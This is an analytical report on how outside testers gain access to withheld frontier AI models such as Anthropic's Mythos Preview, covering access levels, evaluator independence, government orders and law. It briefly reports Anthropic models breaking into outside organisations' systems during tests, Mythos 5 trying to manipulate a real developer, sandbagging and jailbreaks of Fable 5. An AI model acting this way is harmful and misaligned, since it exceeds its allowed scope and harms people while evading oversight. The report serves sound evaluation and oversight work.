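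Garrity concluded that AI's ability to find flaws had been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. But these figures mostly cover attacks by people without Mythos on flaws that defenders had already published. They show that flaws found with AI are not unusually attractive to attackers, but not what attackers would have done with Mythos itself. The period also ended on 30 June, three weeks after Anthropic first released Fable 5. Attackers often take longer than that to exploit a flaw. Half of the vulnerabilities in Garrity's count were not known to be exploited until more than 80 days after publication.

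A rise in attacks by people using AI would be only weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that Mythos can find unknown flaws and write exploits for them. Attackers who use cheap open models against poorly protected systems don't need that ability.

A quiet period would be weak evidence against the claim, too. Anthropic restricted Mythos so that defenders could repair flaws first, and the public versions of similar models have safeguards. If those measures worked, there would be fewer attacks even if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said. Suppose someone thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and expects a quiet six months with 60% probability if it is true and 90% if it is false. After a quiet six months, they should still think it 40% likely:

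0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

A rise in attacks might move them about as far in the other direction. If they thought a rise was 70% likely when the claim was true and 50% likely when it was false, they would end up about 58% confident in the claim.

Individual attacks could be much more informative than the totals. An attacker's records would be direct evidence of the capability if they showed that a model had discovered an unknown flaw and written a working exploit with little human help. Investigators would still need to establish which model the attacker had used and whether an older one could have done the same.

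## How much access an outside tester needs

An evaluator who can use a withheld model can test its abilities directly instead of inferring them from public models, CVE records or partners' reports. They can choose the test software, plant flaws in it, count failures as well as successes, and give a public model the same tools and budget for comparison. The conclusions they can draw depend on what the developer lets them do and see.

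Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes much less access than showing that it lacks one. To show that Mythos Preview can take over a server on a test network, a tester needs only a way to send the model instructions and give it tools. If the model fails, it may lack the capability, but it may also have refused the task, the tester may have run out of time, or the prompts may have been poor. Ruling out these other explanations takes more access. So a tester who thinks a developer has exaggerated the danger may need more access from that developer than one who thinks the danger is real.

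### Access levels 1 to 3

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three dimensions: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the tester has. The aim was to give a concrete meaning to the "appropriate" access that an EU code of practice calls for.

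With black-box access, a tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and lets the tester fine-tune the model (train it further on data of their choice). White-box access gives a full view of the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and the gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output). It also lets the tester fine-tune the model towards any objective.

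Access to a model's log-probabilities, which show how likely it is to choose each possible next word, can save a lot of testing. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester with black-box access needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A tester who can see log-probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer from a few queries. This works for short answers that the tester can specify beforehand, but not for exploits, which a model could write in countless ways.

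Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, including several checkpoints and versions without refusals; read its raw reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | Topics and sources left out of the training data; potentially dangerous topics left in; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training; the model's intended behaviour; its standing instructions, tools and permissions; statements about internal test results; a list of safeguards, and how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days |
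| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on any data; change how it picks words; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Non-public connections to tools and data; the settings the model runs with; how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | See all activations, gradients and raw word scores; fine-tune with a custom objective; inspect the filters directly | A breakdown of the training data and how the developer selected it; the scaffold's design; full internal test reports and transcripts; analysis of how well the safeguards work; filter thresholds and safety training data; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

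AL1 supports only basic assurance. The tester will probably find obvious weaknesses, so Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. With AL2, the tester can fine-tune the model and design tests around its set-up, which makes conclusions about the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards more reliable. AL2 might suit a model with a significant jump in ability. With AL3, the tester can look for the upper limit of the model's abilities and check the developer's reported results against the original records. AL3 might suit a step change in ability when the decision to release depends on the results.

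Mythos Preview fits that last description. Even so, much of AL3 would add little to a test of whether the model can write exploits, since an exploit either works or doesn't. White-box access matters more when a model does badly and the tester suspects it of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum time, 20 business days, although Charnock and colleagues describe the time at AL1 as minimal. Even that was more than many testers had been getting. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly provide AL2 access.

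More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Log-probabilities can help a tester who is short of time, because each query gives more information. Detailed documents help that tester less, because they take time to read. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find by querying a model, even for a tester who has all of its training data.

### Records and versions that outsiders rarely see

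Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data and details, source code, documentation, logs and records of how the company makes decisions. The term also covers custom fine-tuning and "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests.

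Charnock and colleagues put those last two items under black-box and grey-box access. The papers also disagree about a model's written reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues count as black-box and Brundage and colleagues as grey-box. A tester who reports "black-box access" could therefore mean quite different things, and should list what the developer provided.

Training details can change how a tester should interpret other evidence. For example, reading a model's reasoning helps a tester tell a refusal from a lack of ability. But if the developer graded that reasoning during training, the model may have learned to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report. A tester who didn't know this would trust the reasoning too much.

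Logs proved valuable after Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts that METR had requested for its investigation, and before METR had read any, the company noticed a set that its own July search had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

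A tester who has only logs can also draw the wrong conclusion. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the break-ins to biased reasoning and recklessness. An outside tester who could read the transcript but not rerun the model could not have done this experiment.

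Few outsiders had anything like this access when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Those with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch, and evaluators rarely or never received training data, model internals or even basic documentation about training. Some pilots also provided helpful-only versions, a staff interview or the model's reasoning, though sometimes only as a fixed set of examples.

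In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a three-week test through an ordinary interface allows the tester to report finding no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such a test cannot rule out abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, or detect a model the company has kept secret. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a more thorough one costs $1 million or more.

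### How too little access distorts a result

Refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model can write exploits for 40 of 100 flaws but refuses three-quarters of the requests. The tester will see about ten exploits and may report a success rate of 10%. Testing a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse, solves this problem as long as the tester makes clear that the result shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards, and overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards working.

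A short test has a similar effect. The runs that led to Anthropic's break-ins each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Suppose each attempt takes 10 hours, the developer allows ten at once, and the model succeeds once in 200 attempts. In five days of continuous testing, the tester completes 120 attempts and has a 55% chance of seeing no successes. In 20 business days, or four weeks, the tester completes about 670, and the chance falls to about 3%. Allowing only two attempts at once would cancel most of the benefit of the extra time.

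These figures hold only if everything works from the start. Testers also need time to build a scaffold, fix faults and repeat failed runs, and Charnock and colleagues found that they usually can't do this in three weeks or less. Developers could often start outside tests earlier. Anthropic's staff, for example, had used versions of Mythos Preview for about 30 business days before the announcement.

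The drawback of starting early is that the model may change before the developer announces it. According to *METR*, a page in a third-party summary of the system card, METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos Preview on AI research. The snapshot rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but its result may not apply to the model as announced.

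Undisclosed changes to a model during a test can make the results wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers, without telling the testers, have updated a model during a test or switched to a weaker or compressed one when their servers were busy. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of the first 100 attempts, and the provider then switches to a version that succeeds in 10 of the next 100. The tester will report a success rate of 20%, which is wrong for both versions.

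Testers can guard against this by asking for a fixed checkpoint that stays available after the test, so that others can repeat it. They can also run the same small set of tasks at the beginning, middle and end. An early tool called stampr-AI checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its ordinary interface. None of these checks proves that the developer supplied the version its own staff or partners use. Proving that requires someone to compare the tested model with the one running on the company's systems.

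### Giving access without handing over the weights

Most proposals for outside access keep the weights under the developer's control. By 2022, researchers were writing about "structured access", in which outsiders study a model through a controlled interface. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box queries did not reliably find hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, or ways round a model's safeguards. Developers have since put some of these ideas into practice. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work.

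A research interface lets the tester work remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It can include fine-tuning, log-probabilities and even some white-box tools. Each addition increases the security risk. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and a skilled attacker with activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. A dishonest tester could also use a helpful-only version to plan a real attack. Developers can reduce these risks by logging every query, setting accounts to expire and giving each tester only the tools they need.

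An interface protects a model's weights but doesn't contain what the model does, as the break-ins involving Anthropic's models showed. Those models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them with new requirements for testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Evaluators therefore need good security of their own. METR (2026) limits access to most of its services to approved devices, controls which programs its computers can run, and lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see.

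The main weakness of a research interface is that the developer runs it, so the tester can't see which model is answering, and the developer may be able to see the questions. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often would not promise to keep test questions out of future training. A model trained on the questions may do well on the next test because it has memorized the answers.

Testers can see much more if they work on the developer's premises. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff can talk to the six as they would to a colleague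 who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This access goes well beyond any that Brundage and colleagues had found nine months earlier.

On-site testers can do their work without taking files away, but they remember what they have seen and may unintentionally pass on useful knowledge if they later assess a rival company. They also have far more material than they can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would see only a slice of its work. This limit is a good reason to distrust a verdict on the whole company, but it matters less for a specific question, such as how many attempts Mythos Preview needed to exploit a particular flaw.

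Secure enclaves could prevent the tester from copying the model's weights and the developer from learning the test questions. An enclave is an isolated part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and only the results they have agreed to share come out. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but as of January 2026 only with small systems not in commercial use.

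The security of an enclave depends on the chip and its software, so a flaw in either could expose the weights. Enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time. The tester still has to confirm that the developer loaded the right model, and a strict limit on what leaves the enclave makes it hard to investigate an unexpected result. Enclaves are poorly suited to hacking tests because the model has to work on a network for hours. For now, a research interface with a fixed checkpoint and a well-sealed test network is probably the most practical way to test a model like Mythos Preview.

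### Reading the developer's evidence instead

Some outsiders review a developer's evidence without testing the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on the day of the announcement, rates the risk of the model causing serious harm by acting on its own as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It does not cover deliberate misuse by people, so even a perfect review of it would not show whether Anthropic was right about the danger from hackers.

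Anthropic removed some text from the public version because it could help people misuse the model or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. The company's technical staff could read the full version, and Anthropic promised it to some external reviewers. Anthropic said it would ask everyone who reviewed the full text whether the redactions were appropriate.

Some of the redacted text supports important arguments. One redaction follows the argument that Mythos Preview is unlikely to have dangerous goals because Anthropic developed it much as it had developed earlier models, which showed no sign of such goals. Another follows a description of how Anthropic checked that its training tasks did not reward the model for seeking power. Both arguments depend on details of the training, so public readers have to take part of each on trust.

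Readers of the public version can still notice when a claim changes. On 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it revised this to say it saw a path to significant improvement, at least on the kinds of misbehaviour it had already found in Mythos Preview. It also clarified that one stress test had covered a key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Outsiders can also examine the reasoning, and a Redwood Research blog post discusses Anthropic's argument that its tests would probably have caught a Mythos Preview with harmful goals. But outsiders would need the underlying data to judge how well those tests worked.

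For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions, read internal documents, received written answers and interviewed staff. It judged the redactions justified on balance. Because METR knew what had been redacted, its judgment gives the public some reason to accept the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some places could use more analysis.

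Reviewers can also reject a developer's argument without running the model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assessed the danger of Opus 4.6 automating AI research, partly through a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and thought the answers gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It noted that its review did not apply to Mythos Preview.

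A reviewer is much less likely to find a problem that the developer doesn't know about. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had missed a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Someone reading its earlier documents could hardly have found the gap, but a tester who sent the kinds of request the filter was meant to block might have found it quickly.

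For claims about hacking, a review of records would be most useful alongside a test. Without using Mythos Preview, someone with Anthropic's logs could check how the company chose the 1,752 findings behind its projection of 3,900 serious flaws, and count the failed runs it left out of its announcement. They would need access to the model to test it on software that Anthropic did not choose.

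## Who gets access, and on whose terms

A developer that withholds a model normally decides which outsiders may test it, and since June 2026 the US government has sometimes had a say too. People who want more outside testing disagree about who should do it. Every arrangement has a weakness that matters for a model like Mythos Preview:

| Who tests | Expertise | Security | Independence | Breadth |
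|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners the developer picks | Excellent on their own software | Good, since contracts bind a known group | Weak, since they can lose access | Mostly their own systems |
| Government institutes | Strong on hacking | Good | Free of the developer, but not of politics | A few leading models |
| Accredited private auditors | Good, but scarce | Good if accreditation requires it | Depends on who pays and picks them | The whole company |
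| Vetted academics | Wide, including rare specialisms | Uneven | Strong if their funding is separate | Many kinds of software |
| Uninvited testers | Very mixed | They reach only public versions | Strong | Anything already on sale |
| Anyone, after an open release | Very mixed | None, and the developer can't undo it | Complete | Complete |

### Who favours which arrangement

Anthropic and OpenAI have given chosen partners access to their strongest hacking models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Partners can fix the flaws a model finds, but they joined for that purpose and have little reason to count the model's failures. In July, CNBC reported that the White House would have to approve the partner lists from then on, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that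 the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for funding. In comments on a proposed US framework that relies on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers. It also pointed out that the framework's official evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Under those rules, an understaffed institute would have little effect.

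An institute may also depend too much on its own government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials thought an executive order had given CAISI's work to a new group, and it was unclear whether CAISI could still publish its findings. Banks and software maintainers gain little from a test if the government keeps the result to itself.

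Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, partly so that the public does not have to rely on governments having enough skilled staff. The auditors would examine each AI company as a whole, including its internal use of models. A non-profit body would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so their employers could gain from it, but these contributors also know better than most people what access testers lack.

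EFF wanted academics to have the full GPT-2, and Lie and Schneier wanted funded research access to models like Mythos. Academics could cover medical devices and industrial controls, which general evaluators know little about. Many university groups lack secure premises, but they may not need them if an evaluator with better security runs the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when they lack expertise. For example, a specialist in heart monitors could plant flaws in a monitor's software and judge the model's reports while the evaluator ran the model.

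Releasing the weights of Mythos Preview would settle most arguments about its abilities. But attackers would get the model at the same time as everyone else, which would be harmful if Anthropic was right about the danger. The best argument for wide availability is about defence, not testing. In June, security leaders led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, wrote that restricting Anthropic's models hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They were asking the government to let Anthropic sell access again. The company can cut off that access if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall published weights.

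### Protection for people who test without permission

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but a tester who tries to get past its safeguards may break the developer's terms of use. The developer could then close the tester's account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a law or promise that protects researchers from both if they act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to cover only testers who follow established good practice, and to be drafted so that someone remains liable for any harm.

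Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators over their findings, provided that the evaluators follow rules such as leaving users' private data alone. They also agree not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. According to GovConWire, Anthropic has set up a programme on the platform HackerOne through which researchers can submit possible jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. The programme is useful for reporting problems to the company, but a way to report problems does not in itself give researchers a right to make them public.

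A safe harbour does not give anyone access to a withheld model, but it could still help under the arrangement Anthropic adopted in June, in which the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share an underlying model. A tester who gets past Fable's safeguards can see some of what Mythos can do. This also gives Anthropic and the government more reason to worry about who finds such jailbreaks.

### The case for narrow access

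Every additional tester gives attackers another place to steal access from, and evaluators are already targets. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators also need more dangerous versions of a model, such as helpful-only ones, than most partners do.

Tests can do harm even if every tester is honest. In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute turned off Mythos 5's safety filters and set the model to work in simulated networks, but it tried to manipulate a real software developer, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute is one of the world's best-funded evaluators, so a small university group would probably do worse at keeping its tests away from real people.

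People who run the model on real software also learn about unpatched flaws. If 50 groups search the same browser and find the same zero-day, all 50 have to keep it secret until the browser's maker fixes it. Wider access also takes up the time of the developer's security staff. Charnock and colleagues note that setting up safe access requires experienced people whom a company may not be able to spare.

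The benefit of another tester also shrinks. One competent evaluator can find out whether a developer greatly exaggerated, and the tenth will usually add much less. The risk keeps growing with each one. Suppose every organisation with access has a 2% chance per year of a serious breach, independent of the others. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for *n* organisations:

| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
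|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 55 | 67% |
| 200 | 98% |

This is a strong argument against giving hundreds of university groups their own access to Mythos Preview, but a much weaker one against adding five evaluators, because Anthropic had already given the model to about 50 organisations. On these figures, five more evaluators would raise the risk from 64% to 67%. An evaluator with a helpful-only version might be a bigger risk than an ordinary partner, but a developer could limit that risk by bringing the evaluator onto its premises to work.

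Evaluators can also avoid some of the other risks by planting flaws in software instead of searching for new ones, or by using old versions whose flaws the maker has since fixed. None of the arguments for having few testers implies that the developer should choose them.

### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator paid by the companies it tests has a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and they want people who move between developers and auditors to wait a set period first. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, every developer could pay into a fund run by an outside body.

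METR relies on donors. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, and less than 1% of that would have paid for the $400,000 of computing it used at OpenAI. METR therefore doesn't need developers to provide computing, though most academics still do. Donors can have their own views about AI, so an evaluator should disclose its donors too.

The choice of tests matters as much as payment. A developer that chooses the tests can pick software on which its model does well, or badly if it wants the model to seem harmless. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should set their own measures and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. They also want standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that each developer engage at least one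 qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. If the developer picks the evaluator, it can still shop around for a lenient one.

A developer may reasonably want to correct factual errors in a report and remove trade secrets or details of unfixed flaws, but it should not be able to change the conclusion. METR's arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report* came close to this. METR gave each company a private report and let it approve which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but the companies had no editorial control. A company could still approve only the evidence that favours it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating publicly whether the removed material would have changed its conclusion.

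Good access terms can make the results more informative as well as more credible. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that broad and deep access for the *Frontier Risk Report* let METR put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR also thinks that regularly assessing a whole company is more promising than assessing each model at its public release. This would suit withheld models, which may never be released.

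An evaluator needs access that nobody can withdraw because of an unwelcome result. A contract could guarantee access to a fixed checkpoint until the evaluator publishes its findings, and require the developer to give written reasons if it ends the work early.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will answer their questions. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked on issues closely related to outside testing. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers and OpenAI disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

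Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. According to the Associated Press, Korbak wrote that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI gave no details about what had been wrong with those conversations. Korbak also said that OpenAI put nothing in writing, KJZZ reported. Mikita Balesni recalled being told in an exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni took this to imply a leak of the company's intellectual property, and denied leaking any. The researchers wrote in their joint letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

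Jasmine Wang said that OpenAI gave a different reason, which was Wang's access to an executive's email inbox. Wang said the access had once been necessary for work, and that Wang had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. All three thought the official reasons were not the real ones. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied that the firings had anything to do with speaking out. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included continued work with outside testers. OpenAI has not publicly detailed the violations, and METR declined to comment.

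An outsider would need the missing details to judge the dispute. OpenAI's account would look much stronger if Korbak sent METR secrets unrelated to the investigation. If Korbak only answered METR's questions within the agreed scope, the dismissal would look like punishment for helping an evaluator. Wang's case suggests that contact with METR does not explain all three firings.

Whichever account is right, staff who remain at OpenAI may tell evaluators as little as possible if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. The researchers said they feared such an effect. A developer could reduce it by giving its employees and the evaluator the same written rules about what they may discuss.

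### The order of 12 June 2026

A government can also force a developer to end access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

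The government was worried about a possible jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. According to a letter from US senators that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in August, the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The senators criticised the process and its lack of transparency.

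On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by the next day. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile and argued that it undercut safety efforts worldwide.

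The order's wording covered foreign evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute had been testing Fable 5 only days earlier. Xander Davies, who leads its team for attacking models' safeguards, wrote on 9 June about finding a jailbreak with a colleague within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. The Stack, which reported this, could not tell whether the finding had contributed to the order.

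Neither Anthropic nor the institute seems to have said publicly whether the British testers lost their access. If their accounts worked like those of other customers, they lost it. The institute was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, so any interruption lasted six weeks at most. Even an 18-day interruption would have used up more than half of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum. The order would also have applied to foreign staff at American evaluators, so an evaluator cannot avoid this risk just by having a US office.

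### Agreements with the American and British institutes

Both institutes test models under voluntary agreements. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, President Trump signed an executive order that promised a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before wider release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing scheme. Later that month, OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported, even though the White House had just asked OpenAI to stagger a release.

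Outsiders can't judge how thorough the American testing is. In September the government was still refusing to publish its AI security framework, and organisations on both the left and the right asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The British agreements came into doubt on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given it to the UK institute first, although American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model. In September, after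 months of talks, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5.

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

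Anthropic did not explain its decision, but the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had checked them. The British government announced on 12 October that its institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement did not list all of them (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*), so it did not show whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

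The institute had published unwelcome findings about both companies' models in August, a few weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that these findings led to the decision to leave the institute out, and the White House's request is enough to explain it. But when developers grant access voluntarily, an evaluator can never be sure why one left it out.

### What the law requires

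Laws could make access less dependent on goodwill, but few of them require anyone outside the company to test a model:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside testing | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for developers that sign | Required, with exceptions | Generally not covered before the model enters the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose it | Covered by risk plans and reports to the state |
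| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional | Probably covered, since the law largely follows California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Audits could reach them |

The EU Code asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test models for severe risks, and to give those evaluators appropriate access, information and time. There are two main exceptions. A developer does not need an outside evaluator for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. Nor does it need one if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

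A model that is much better at hacking than its predecessors should not qualify for the exception for similarly safe models. The exception for developers who search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one is more worrying, because few evaluators have both the skill and the security to test such a model. The Code's access requirement is also open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code does not specify what any of these involve.

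California's law covers internal use more directly. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use, and send the state summaries of their assessments. Anthropic's Model 2 would fall under this rule. But the state receives the company's own judgement, and the public does not get the underlying tests. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will give them 72 hours and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

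Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because an annual audit does not depend on a product launch, an auditor could examine a model that the company never sells. But an auditor could also confirm that a company followed its safety plan without testing the model itself, for example by prompting it to write an exploit.

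The Massachusetts Senate passed a provision in July that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the bill will die unless the two chambers agree by 5 January 2027.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

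In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before using it internally as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Evaluators would also work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

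Amodei also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to study a model otherwise available only to the company's staff. They would have at least twice the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, about half of that minimum.

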